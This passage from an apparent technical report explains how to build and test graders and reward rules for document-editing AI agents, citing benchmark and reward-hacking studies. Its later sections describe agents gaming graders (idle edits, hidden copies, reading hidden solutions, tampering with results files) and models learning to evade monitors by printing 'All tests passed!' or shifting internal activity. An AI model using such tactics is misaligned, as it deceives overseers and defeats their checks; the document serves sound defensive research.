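The agreement figures count a pair as "not reversed" even if the RewardPack scores both outputs equally, so a set of checks that gave every output the same score would reach 100 percent. The system may also have had access to some of these outputs while building the checks, so the figures don't show how well a RewardPack would rank new ones.

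The improvement in consistency is promising but uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 19 points on the office tasks and −1.5 to 12.2 points on Claw-Eval. Always delivering the revised version gave more consistent results than letting the system choose, but lower average scores. The feedback from the checks may therefore matter more for consistency than the final selection.

Extra computing could also explain some of the gain. Each round produces three candidate versions and requires many model calls to build checks, give feedback and rank the results, whereas the agent alone makes one attempt per run. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether the same amount of computing, spent on more attempts and an ordinary model judge, would do as well. The system's choices scored higher than random choices from the same candidates, by 1.8 points on the office tasks and 2.4 on Claw-Eval.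 But the Jury reads the documents as well as the receipts, and the records don't show how often the receipts determined the ranking.

Feng and colleagues suggest using a RewardPack as the reward in reinforcement learning but did not test this. Two revisions give an agent little opportunity to find a loophole in the checks, so the results don't show whether an agent would find one over thousands of training attempts.

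### Evidence from outside the document

Sometimes the fault is in what the agent did, and a grader that reads only the finished document might miss it. In one Claw-Eval task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Many wordings of the message would be acceptable, but the agent has to ask which Zhang is meant before it sends anything. Nine of the 14 models tested scored zero in all three attempts because they sent the message without asking.

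Ye and colleagues combine three sources of evidence. A trace records the agent's tool calls and their results. Each simulated service, such as email or a calendar, keeps its own log of the requests it receives. After the agent stops, the system takes a snapshot of the files and the state of the workspace. The system adds grading scripts and reference answers to the workspace only at that point, so the agent can't read them while it works.

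Ye and colleagues tested what a model would miss if it graded runs without the service logs or snapshots. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run and the grader's source code. Across runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system had found, or 44 percent. These included irreversible actions taken before the user had confirmed them. It also missed 15 of 118 failures to recover from technical errors. When the researchers added runs by nine more models, Gemini missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 39 percent.

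Even with the complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and one more technical failure, and it raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. The full system did better because it ran the safety rules as code, while the judge had to apply them by reading. For a rule such as "do not send the report outside the team", a designer should therefore write a program that checks each recipient in the email log against a list of approved addresses.

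A stronger judge might narrow this gap, since Gemini 3 Flash is no longer a leading model. The comparison also counts only violations that the coded rules detected, so it can't show what those rules miss. When human reviewers checked the disagreements without knowing which grader had flagged each case, they confirmed all 12 safety violations and 13 of the 15 technical failures that the judge had missed.

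The record can also show whether an agent used its sources. Ye and colleagues classified 648 cases in which a model failed the same task three times. The most common cause, at 21.9 percent, was acting on an assumption without reading the supplied data. If the record shows that an agent wrote the weekly summary without opening the jobs workbook, a grader has good reason to distrust every figure in the summary.

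*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, applies similar checks to 169 personal tasks, such as managing money or looking for a job. The main grader, GPT-5.6, receives the agent's final response, any files it made and a list of differences between the system's starting and final states. It must confirm that every file the agent claims to have made exists, and it may give credit only for actions the agent completed. If an agent says it has submitted an application, for example, the submission should appear among the differences. A separate grader sets the score to zero if the agent used internal parts of the test system that a real website would be unlikely to expose.

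Comparing a submitted document with its starting file would catch an agent that said it had tidied the whole report but had changed only the title.

The LifeVal grader is still a model following instructions, the arrangement that failed in the Claw-Eval experiment, but it has the advantages of a stronger model, GPT-5.6, and a list of differences that is usually shorter than a full log. In a test on 30 of the tasks, its average score was 84.2 percent, close to the human graders' 83.6 percent, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.86. Yang and colleagues don't report how often it gave credit for an action the agent hadn't completed, which matters more here than the average.

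### Editing a document and reversing the edit

A grader can also test for damage by having a model undo its own edit and comparing the result with the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) uses this test in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52. The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses plain text files instead of Office documents.

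In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. If it has made no mistakes, the result matches the original:

score = similarity(original, reverse(edit(original)))

The grader needs only the original file and a good measure of similarity, not a correct version of the split accounts. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that extracts and compares the content. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. The score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it becomes 0.2 kilograms.

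The researchers tested 19 models on chains of ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows the average scores of the three best models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

By the end, these three had lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98. Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

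Sudden drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for about 80 percent or more of the total loss, so a user who checked a few good edits could easily miss the bad one. The leading models also tended to corrupt content more than delete it. Missing content accounted for only about a quarter of the loss from the Claude 4.6 models, and content that was present but wrong accounted for the rest. A check on the document's length or its list of sections would miss most of these errors.

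### An agent that does nothing

An agent that made no edits would get a perfect score. It could return the accounts unchanged when asked to split them and again when asked to merge them, and the final file would match the original exactly. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The researchers' main safeguard was to check afterwards whether the models had attempted the edits. GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 steps and judged that the models had fully or partly attempted 93.8 percent of them. In 3 percent, the model returned the input unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced unrelated content. The researchers also required every edit to transform existing content, because a model that only had to add a paragraph could reverse the edit by deleting that paragraph.

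This is reasonable evidence that idleness didn't produce the published scores, but the score still isn't safe to use as a reward, because the review was separate from it and an idle agent would still have earned full marks. The review also checked only whether the model had tried, not whether the edit was right. In 16.7 percent of the steps, the model attempted only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues note that these partial attempts may have made the models look better than they were.

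Laban and colleagues warn that an agent trained on this score might learn to do nothing, or to keep a copy of the original inside the edited version to restore later. In a workbook, the copy could sit on a hidden sheet. They suggest a reward that covers both following the instruction and preserving the content.

For many edits, a grader could check the document halfway through. If an agent is splitting accounts by type of expense, for example, the grader could check after the split, without a reference answer, that there is one file for each type, that every entry appears in exactly one file, and that the totals add up to the original total. An unchanged file fails the first test, and an extra copy of the entries fails the second.

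Round trips are of little use for the vaguest requests. Laban and colleagues exclude edits such as "improve the writing style" because no instruction could lead back to a single original. They can include some edits that lose information if they ask the model to keep a record. For example, when the model reorders the sections of a report, it also saves the old order in a separate file. But a summary can't be reversed this way unless the model keeps the full text. The method therefore suits large reorganisations with precise instructions better than requests that depend on taste.

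### What still needs judgement

A weekly summary can pass every factual check and still be poor. It might report all 36 finished jobs correctly but mention an overdue job for the largest client only in the last line. Someone has to judge whether it emphasises the right things, whether its recommendations follow from the evidence, and whether its tone and layout suit the reader. A language model can do some of this judging, but an agent trained on its scores can learn to exploit the weaknesses of rubric judges described earlier.

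Models seem to judge better when the question is narrow. On 300 randomly chosen criteria from Claw-Eval, model judges gave exactly the same score as people 95 percent of the time. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely whole documents matched in meaning. On the harder cases, where the two documents were similar in length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with those of the specialised programs. It tended to score damaged documents too highly because they still looked much like the originals. The tasks and judges differ too much for a direct comparison, and the specialised programs make mistakes too. Still, a model can probably answer "Does the summary mention the overdue job in its first paragraph?" more reliably than "Is this a good summary?"

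More context can also let a grader assess a matter of taste. Yang and colleagues give the example of "What should I have for dinner?", which has no general answer, but a response is much easier to grade with the person's preferences and recent meals. In LifeVal, the person who wrote each task also wrote its rubric, and had to have done the task several times in real life. For an office report, the equivalent would be a rubric from the manager who reads it, along with the team's style guide and a few earlier reports the manager liked.

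Evidence can't settle every difference between two versions of a document. Feng and colleagues instruct their Jury to record a tie when it can't support a preference, which is better than rewarding an agent for matching one judge's taste.

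## How is a grader tested before agents are trained on it?

A designer can test a grader on submissions whose correct verdicts are known, then compare its verdicts on real agent work with people's verdicts. In published tests, document graders rejected nearly all the errors their designers planted. Whether they accept unusual but correct edits is less well tested. Any error rate measured before training can also become inaccurate once training starts.

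### A sequence of tests

The table shows five tests a designer could run on a grader for OBM-032, the California electricity task. The designer prepares the submissions, so the tests don't require an agent.

| Submission | Example | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The designer's own corrected files | Pass | A broken check or a bad reference |
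| Null submission | The starting files, or no files at all | Fail | Credit for content that was already there |
| Planted error | A correct edit with one raw record changed | Fail | A missing check |
| Near miss | The right total in the chart, the old one in the workbook behind it | Fail | A check that is too loose |
| Valid alternative | A correct edit with the conclusions reworded | Pass | A check that is too strict |

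The sixth test uses real submissions from agents. People label a sample of accepted and rejected work without seeing the grader's verdicts. This is the only test that can find mistakes the designer didn't think of.

### Reference answers and null submissions

If a grader rejects its own reference answer, no agent can pass except by luck. Wu and Wu report that their grader accepted all 100 references, 50 for the easy tasks and 50 for the hard ones. Park and colleagues also submitted the reference document for each of the 303 cases in their comparison with human judges.

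This test can't show that the reference is right, because the designer may have built the reference and the checks on the same mistaken assumption. Ding and colleagues tested their references separately by having nine annotators first make the formatting edits themselves, using only the document and the instruction. The annotators then opened the reference and rated whether it was correct and whether it agreed with their own version. The researchers dropped a case if all three annotators in a group found it faulty, and 280 of 312 cases remained. The annotators' versions would also make good test submissions, because they were made without knowing what the grader checks for.

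A null submission, which returns the files unchanged, should fail every task that requires an edit. Wu and Wu's grader rejected the unchanged files on all 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. On the hard tasks, those files scored 0 out of 100 for the requested changes and 100 for preservation. Preservation makes up a fifth of the overall score, so an agent that did nothing would still earn about 20 points. The designer should therefore test the score used in training as well as the strict pass/fail verdict.

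The best-known failure of this test comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The correct outcome was an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing passed.

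The same problem can arise in document editing when the agent should refuse or ask a question. If a request to correct a total comes with two conflicting approvals, a good agent leaves the workbook unchanged and asks which one applies. The grader must therefore check whether the agent asked, as well as checking the files.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, and seven had flaws in their tasks. Some flaws made agents look worse than they were. In OSWorld's browser section, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. An office grader could break similarly after a software update, so designers should rerun the reference answers regularly.

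### Planted errors and near misses

For each easy task, Wu and Wu took a correct edit and added one unrelated change. In one test file, both requested updates were right, but a cell on a purchases sheet had been overwritten. The grader rejected all 50 files, although their average partial score was 90 out of 100. A grader with a pass mark of 80 would have accepted most or all of them.

Wu and Wu also tested the grader on nearly correct edits. It rejected text that looked like a date where the task required a real date, and a typed number where the task required a formula. On the hard tasks, it rejected all 12 faulty variants, whose errors included changes in the wrong place, unauthorised changes and missing files. Twelve variants are few for 50 tasks with at least 34 checks each.

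*DocOps* reports a larger test. The researchers took 36 outputs that both the grader and a human reviewer had accepted, and damaged each one in five ways:

| Damage | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content changed | 35 of 36 | 1 |
| Native structure corrupted | 33 of 36 | 3 |
| Protected content changed | 34 of 36 | 2 |
| Output file deleted | 36 of 36 | 0 |
| File corrupted but extension kept | 36 of 36 | 0 |
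| Total | 174 of 180 | 6 |

The 96.7 percent total slightly overstates the grader's ability because it includes deleted and corrupted files, which surface checks could catch. Without those two rows, the grader caught 102 of 108 errors, or 94.4 percent. It did worst on native structure, where the damage may not show on the page.

The researchers describe one of the six misses, a change to how a worksheet is displayed in a task that only required rewriting some content. They consider the miss acceptable because the content was intact. That seems reasonable for one task, but a designer should decide before the test which changes matter, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse whatever the grader missed.

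Planted errors also can't show how often a grader misses the errors agents make. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of models that predict whether a research paper will be accepted, makes this point about its own planted corruptions. Designers tend to plant errors they have already thought of and usually written checks for, but an agent may make a mistake they never considered.

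### Valid alternatives

Designers seem to neglect testing graders on harmless variations of a correct edit, although this is the main way to find false fails before agents run into them. Wu and Wu propose a set of such variations, including legitimate paraphrases, equivalent formulas and renumbered style identifiers, but they haven't built it. Testing their grader on one exact figure and one paraphrase could have exposed its trouble with the rounded reference and the speaker notes.

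A designer can produce many alternative versions with little effort. For a spreadsheet, they can swap in an equivalent formula, or open the reference in another office program and save it again. For a Word document, they can make the same edit through a menu and through a script, which may store it differently. A person should still check each version, since saving a file in another program can damage it.

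### Labelling a blind sample

For *DocOps*, a doctoral student in computer science reviewed 128 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 122 (95.3 percent). Of the other six, three were false passes and three were false fails.

In one false pass, the agent put the slides in the right order but also changed the slide size for the whole deck, which no check covered. Changing the slide size can disturb the layout of every slide, so a user might well object, although the researchers call it a peripheral property. In one false fail, the agent correctly removed a blank first page but failed because the grader required the file to store the page break in a particular way.

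The agreement rate isn't enough to calculate the false-pass rate, which depends on how many of the 128 outputs were bad. Three false passes would be 5 percent of 60 bad outputs, but 15 percent of 20. The audit also used only one reviewer, so it can't measure how often two qualified people would disagree.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of an error rate. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, a blind audit of 20 edits found no invalid ones, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of invalid edits ran from 0 to 16.8 percent. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of a grader's passes are false, a designer would need people to review about 300 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones.

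Reviewing only disputed verdicts can miss errors in the undisputed ones. In the same study, the author reviewed 30 disputed items and found 14 invalid or uncertain. Those 14 were about 1.4 percent of the 1,002 items that had passed the main check, but the true error rate could be higher because nobody had reviewed most of the undisputed items this way.

Wu and Wu have designed a blind study of their grader but haven't carried it out. Two reviewers would judge 72 submissions, eight for each combination of product and difficulty level. In each group of eight from easy or medium tasks, four would be submissions the grader had accepted and four would be ones it had rejected. The reviewers would label the submissions independently before discussing any disagreements.

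When a sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs, the designer has to weight the results by how many outputs the grader accepted and rejected overall. Suppose a grader accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, and people review 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. They find 5 bad files among the accepted and 10 good files among the rejected. In the sample, the grader accepted 5 of 45 bad files, or 11 percent. Across all 1,000 outputs, that works out to about 90 bad files among the 900 accepted and 80 among the 100 rejected, so the grader's real false-pass rate is about 90 out of 170, or 53 percent.

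### Repairing a check without breaking it

When a test reveals a bad check, the repair can introduce a new mistake. Feng and colleagues have a rule to prevent this in Reward Engine, the Huawei system that writes its own checks. The system generates three kinds of test case: control cases that should pass, error cases that break one criterion, and boundary cases that are near misses. Other language models label each case without seeing the checks or the reason for the test. Every case goes into a permanent ledger.

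The system accepts a repair only if it meets three conditions:

1. The repaired check still gives the right verdict, according to the labels, on every case the old check got right.
2. It corrects at least one of the newly found mistakes.
3. It reaches a verdict on every case in the ledger.

The system also tests the repair on new boundary cases. If the repair fails any of these requirements, the old check stays.

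Wu and Wu's rounding problem shows how the rule would work. The table compares the old check, which allows almost no difference from the rounded reference, with two possible repairs.

| Figure in the submission | Label | Old check | Allow 5% difference | Allow 50 MWh difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,075,500, the rounded reference | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20,075,477, the approved figure | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
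| 20,705,477, the original error | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 20,075,747, a new typing error | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A 5 percent tolerance fixes the false fail but also passes two wrong figures that the old check failed, so the system would reject this repair. It would accept the 50 MWh tolerance, which gives the right verdict in all four cases.

The rule depends on the labels being correct. If the labelling model had compared the approved figure with the rounded reference and marked it "Fail", the old check would have appeared right in all four cases, and the system would have had no reason to repair it. If the system had later tried the 50 MWh tolerance to fix some other mistake, the rule would have blocked the change for accepting the approved figure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule enforces wrong labels as strictly as correct ones, and they didn't measure the labels'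 accuracy. Having a person check the labels of disputed cases would reduce this risk.

The guarantee also covers only the cases in the ledger and only the repairs made during this testing stage. The system doesn't have to follow the same rule when it updates its checks between rounds. Under the third condition, a single case on which no version of the check can reach a verdict blocks every later repair.

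### Audits by agents that look for exploits

A more aggressive test is to have an agent search for ways to pass without doing the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that does this with a coding agent, Claude Code. The agent reads a benchmark's source code, lists its weaknesses and writes an exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

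BenchJack audited ten benchmarks of coding, web browsing, desktop work and other tasks, and reported 219 flaws. On nine of them, its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging flaws had little to do with how carefully each task's checks were written. Often the agent could change something the grader trusted, such as a results file, or alter an environment the two shared, and even excellent native-state checks would not have helped.

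These scores measure what a determined attacker with the source code can do, not how often ordinary agents cheat. But a loophole that nobody would find by accident still matters in training, because the agent gets so many attempts.

The researchers also had a coding agent patch the flaws and then ran BenchJack again. Nearly all the patches stopped the original exploit, but on most benchmarks BenchJack soon found another. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. But on the four benchmarks that the researchers judged to have safer designs, three rounds of patching cut the share from near 100 percent to under 10 percent. It reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, though this means only that BenchJack found no further exploits.

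Most of the fixes are standard security practice. For document graders, the most relevant ones are to:

- copy the agent's files out of its workspace and grade them where the agent has no access;
- keep reference answers and grading code out of the workspace;
- treat text inside a document as material to grade, and never as instructions to a model judge;
- count a submission that crashes the grader as unresolved or failed, and never as passed.

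Zhu and colleagues describe repairs to the grader for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in a database log without confirming that the command had run, which inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Another check was too easy to pass because agents could contact a server directly instead of making the application contact it. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing that check in trial runs. An unexpectedly high pass rate on a hard document task would likewise be a good reason to open some of the files.

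### Planting loopholes on purpose

Exploit searches test the grader, but a designer may also want to know how readily a particular agent will use a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants known loopholes in text games so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. The agent plays a game such as Wordle and can look through a simulated file system. One hidden file contains the solution, and another contains game code with a bug the agent can exploit. In two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent reads.

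Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 percent of runs included at least one exploit, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models have since replaced many of the 12. How often a model used one loophole did not reliably predict how often it used another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10 percent.

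In separate experiments with five of the models, exploits generally became more common as the games got harder. Telling the models not to hack made exploits less common but didn't eliminate them. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the hidden solution. After using it once, a model almost always used it again. A test with only a few attempts per task could therefore miss behaviour that appears later in training.

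The automatic detection can overcount exploits because Roth and colleagues count any reading of the hidden solution, even if the agent opened the file while exploring and never used the answer. For document editing, a designer could leave a decoy file that looks like a reference workbook and contains a distinctive wrong number. If that number appeared in the submission, the agent must have copied it. This would measure the agent's willingness to use the decoy, but it wouldn't reveal unknown loopholes in the grader.

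### How many passes are false?

The share of a grader's passes that are false rises as the agent's success rate falls. If *g* is the share of outputs that are good, *f* the false-pass rate and *r* the false-fail rate, then:

share of passes that are false = (1 − g) × f / [(1 − g) × f + g × (1 − r)]

The table applies this to Park and colleagues' native-state checks, which have a false-pass rate of 5.5 percent and a false-fail rate of 16.8 percent.

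| Good outputs per 1,000 | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Overall pass rate | Passes that are false | Fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 541 | 19 | 56% | 3% | 25% |
| 200 | 166 | 44 | 21% | 21% | 4% |
| 50 | 42 | 52 | 9% | 56% | 1% |

The first row is close to Park and colleagues' own sample, in which people accepted 65 percent of the documents. In the second row, the grader is the same but the agent is weaker, and a fifth of the passes would be false. This can't be seen from the pass rate, which is 21 percent and close to the true success rate of 20 percent, because the 44 false passes nearly cancel out the 34 false fails.

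The error rates are also uncertain. Park and colleagues' false-pass rate is based on 5 false passes among 91 bad documents, so its 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.8 to 12.4 percent. Across that interval, the share of passes that are false in the second row ranges from about 8 to 37 percent, even if the false-fail rate is exactly right.

### Why training changes the error rates

A false-pass rate is an average over the bad outputs in the test. A grader may catch some kinds of mistake every time and never catch others. During training, the mistakes it catches become rarer and the ones it misses become more common.

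Suppose the agent in the second row makes two kinds of bad file. The grader always accepts 44 of the 800 because they share a flaw it can't detect, and always rejects the other 756. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the frequency of accepted kinds of output relative to rejected ones. The table shows the result after five rounds.

| Output | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
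| Good, accepted | 16.6% | 70.8% |
| Bad, accepted | 4.4% | 18.7% |
| Good, rejected | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Bad, rejected | 75.6% | 10.0% |
| False-pass rate | 5.5% | 65% |

Good outputs have risen from 20 to 71 percent, but the unchanged grader now accepts 65 percent of the bad files. The share of passes that are false stays at 21 percent only because the example assumes that good edits and undetected bad ones increase at the same rate. If the undetected flaw is easier to produce than a real edit, or the agent finds another flaw that the grader misses, that share will rise, much as undeserved credit did in Scale AI's training with the weaker judge.

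The pass rate can sometimes show that the old error rates no longer apply. With a false-fail rate of 16.8 percent, even a perfect agent would pass only 83.2 percent of the time. After training, the agent in the example passes 89.5 percent of the time, which would be impossible at the original rates. The change could be harmless if the agent has only learned to make its good edits in the form the grader expects.

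People have to open the files to find out which has happened. During training, a designer can repeat the blind review on a random sample of recently accepted outputs. The designer can then add each false pass to the set of planted errors, so that the next version of the grader has to reject it.

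## How should separate checks become one reward?

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each attempt, so the designer must choose how to combine the results of the separate checks. This choice can matter as much as the checks themselves. For example, an agent that corrects California's total everywhere but also rewrites some raw records scores 0.95 out of 1 under one common rule and zero under another.

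### Three rules and four submissions

Let S be the share of target checks that a submission passes, and P the share of preservation checks. The three usual rules are:

```
weighted sum:      reward = 0.8 × S + 0.2 × P
gate times score:  reward = G × score     (G is 1 if the gate passes, 0 if it fails)
strict pass:       reward = 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0
```

The weights in the sum come from the partial scores that Wu and Wu give on most of their hard tasks. OBM-032 is a medium task, so its weights may differ.

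Adding up the scores from separate checks gives the agent credit for content it never touched, which is why unchanged files get 20 points out of 100 on those hard tasks. On the easy tasks, a readable file is worth 10 points, intact structure 10, the requested change 70 and intact content elsewhere 10, so an unchanged file would get 30. Wu and Wu use these scores for diagnosis, not as training rewards.

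The table applies the rules to OBM-032, using the eight criteria of the strong rubric. Four target checks cover the workbook figure, the chart's own data, the workbook behind the chart, and the conclusions. Four preservation checks cover the formula, the raw records, the other figures, and everything else. The file gate tests whether both files exist and open, and multiplies the weighted sum. The preservation gate requires all four preservation checks to pass, and multiplies S.

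| Submission | S | P | Weighted sum | File gate | Preservation gate | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Workbook and conclusions corrected, chart left alone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Everything corrected, but raw records rewritten | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The file gate makes no difference here because all four submissions open. It would reject text files named as Word documents, as the gate in Tan and colleagues' experiment did.

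The preservation gate is much harsher and gives the damaged edit the same score as no edit. That may be right for raw records, but on the hard tasks it would have given zero to every set of files Codex delivered, whether the damage was serious or trivial.

### What an agent would learn from each rule

Preservation credit has no effect on training if every attempt in a group gets the same amount. It harms training when an agent that tries and fails scores lower than one that does nothing.

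Suppose seven of eight attempts fail every target check and break one protected item, while the eighth returns the files unchanged. The weighted sum is 0.15 for each of the seven and 0.20 for the eighth. After the usual division by the standard deviation, the eighth attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so the agent would learn to leave difficult files unchanged.

A strict pass avoids this mistake, but gives no learning signal when every attempt fails, as happened on Wu and Wu's hard tasks.

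### A middle rule

A reward can give partial credit, as a sum does, and keep most of the rigour of requiring every check to pass. The rule below is one proposed way to do this and has not been tested.

The simplest change to the sum is to withhold preservation credit until at least one target check passes. The unchanged files then score zero, but the other three scores stay the same. The damaged edit still gets 0.95. An agent's first correct change earns 0.4, half of that for content it left alone, so an agent could make the easiest change and stop.

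Multiplying S by P works better, because the preservation credit then grows with the amount of work done. The four submissions score 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To widen the gap below a correct edit, the designer can reserve half of the reward for a strict pass:

```
reward = F × (0.5 × S × P + 0.5 × A)

F = 1 if the required files exist and open, otherwise 0
A = 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0
```

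The unchanged files now score 0, the partial edit 0.25, the damaged edit 0.375 and the correct edit 1. Any submission that fails a check scores below 0.5.

The next table shows the advantages for a group of eight attempts under three of the rules.

| Submission | Number | Weighted sum | Strict pass | Middle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files | 4 | −0.91 | −0.38 | −0.73 |
| Chart left alone | 2 | +0.33 | −0.38 | +0.05 |
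| Raw records rewritten | 1 | +1.41 | −0.38 | +0.44 |
| Correct edit | 1 | +1.57 | +2.65 | +2.38 |

The weighted sum reinforces the damaged edit almost as strongly as the correct one, while the middle rule reinforces the damaged edit about a fifth as strongly. If all eight attempts fail, the middle rule can still rank those that made some progress. On the hard tasks, Codex's delivered files averaged about 45 percent on target checks and 81 percent on preservation, and a file with those scores would earn a reward of roughly 0.18. In the earlier example with seven failed attempts and one idle attempt, every reward is zero, so the agent learns nothing, but it also doesn't learn to be idle.

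The rule also has weaknesses. When a group contains no correct edit, a damaged one can get the largest advantage. If the raw records must never change, the designer should add a check that they are unchanged to the gate F. Because half the reward is reserved for a strict pass, a checker that wrongly rejects a reworded conclusion cuts a correct edit's reward from 1 to 0.375, whereas the weighted sum would still give it 0.8. If the right response is to leave the files alone and ask a question, the designer has to make the question a target check, or the agent gets no reward for asking it.

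### Partial credit and empty actions

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) also adds partial credit, for agents that write code and work in a terminal. Each attempt earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The method also divides the agent's work into stages and checks whether each one met its goal. Meeting the goal adds 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one, and missing it subtracts the same amount. A step in a failed attempt therefore earns at most −0.8, while one in a successful attempt normally earns at least 0.5.

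The stage credit applies only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75 percent do, because in those cases outcomes alone give the agent little to learn from. Someone training a document-editing agent could likewise use partial scores only when strict passes are very rare or very common.

A language model judges some of the stage goals, and an agent can fool it with empty actions. If a goal requires repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the agent can rerun the same test command several times. Programs therefore check for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks give −1 or 0, so an agent can't raise its score by passing them. A flagged step gets −1 or less even if the whole attempt succeeds.

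After 30 steps of training with this penalty, a 9-billion-parameter model fixed 56.0 percent of the bugs in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. When trained without the penalty, the model fixed 49.4 percent and repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before training. The comparison is short and appears to rest on one run of each version, but the change in behaviour fits the explanation.

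The same penalty would have caught Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's slide agent, which called `review_deck` on every turn. In document editing, though, reopening a file after an edit is useful, so a program should penalise a second look only if nothing has changed since the first.

### Penalising suspected cheating

A designer can also have a monitor look for cheating and reduce the reward when it finds any. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, with ten runs of each setup. In the main experiment, the model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. It could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests.

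One monitor was a language model that judged the answers. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. With a simple penalty from either monitor, the trained model still learned to cheat in most runs.

The model also learned to mislead the monitors. Among cheating answers, 29 percent included an explanation after the code with the judge, compared with 5 percent without it. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent, and a few answers printed "All tests passed!". Against the probe, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made, then shifted its internal activity to avoid detection. An agent that edits documents might learn to add a reassuring change log if a judge relied on such logs.

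A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit.

The expected rewards show why a 90 percent monitor can work if its errors stay random. They assume a penalty of 3 and an honest success rate of 35 percent:

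```
cheating:         3.5 − 0.9 × 3              = 0.80
honest attempts:  0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3   = 1.25
```

By the same arithmetic, cheating earns a higher reward once accuracy falls below about 82 percent. In three of the runs, the real judge's accuracy on cheating answers fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same runs, so the tricks also worked on them.

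Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor's verdict:

| Design | Treatment of a suspicious attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive penalty | Loses reward in proportion to the monitor's score | Suppressed cheating more, but at the highest weight 40 percent of runs collapsed into wrong answers |
| Threshold penalty | Loses a fixed amount above a set score | Gave a weaker signal, and light penalties failed to stop cheating |
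| Screening | Drops out of training | Stopped the model from hiding its internal activity from the probe, but not from exploiting the probe's existing errors; no benefit with the judge |

Stronger judges worked better in training, although they had scored about the same as weaker ones beforehand. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with the weakest. Easier problems also helped. Without any monitor, models learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60 percent of runs on the easy ones, probably because a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. Someone training a document-editing agent could therefore start with small edits and introduce longer ones later.

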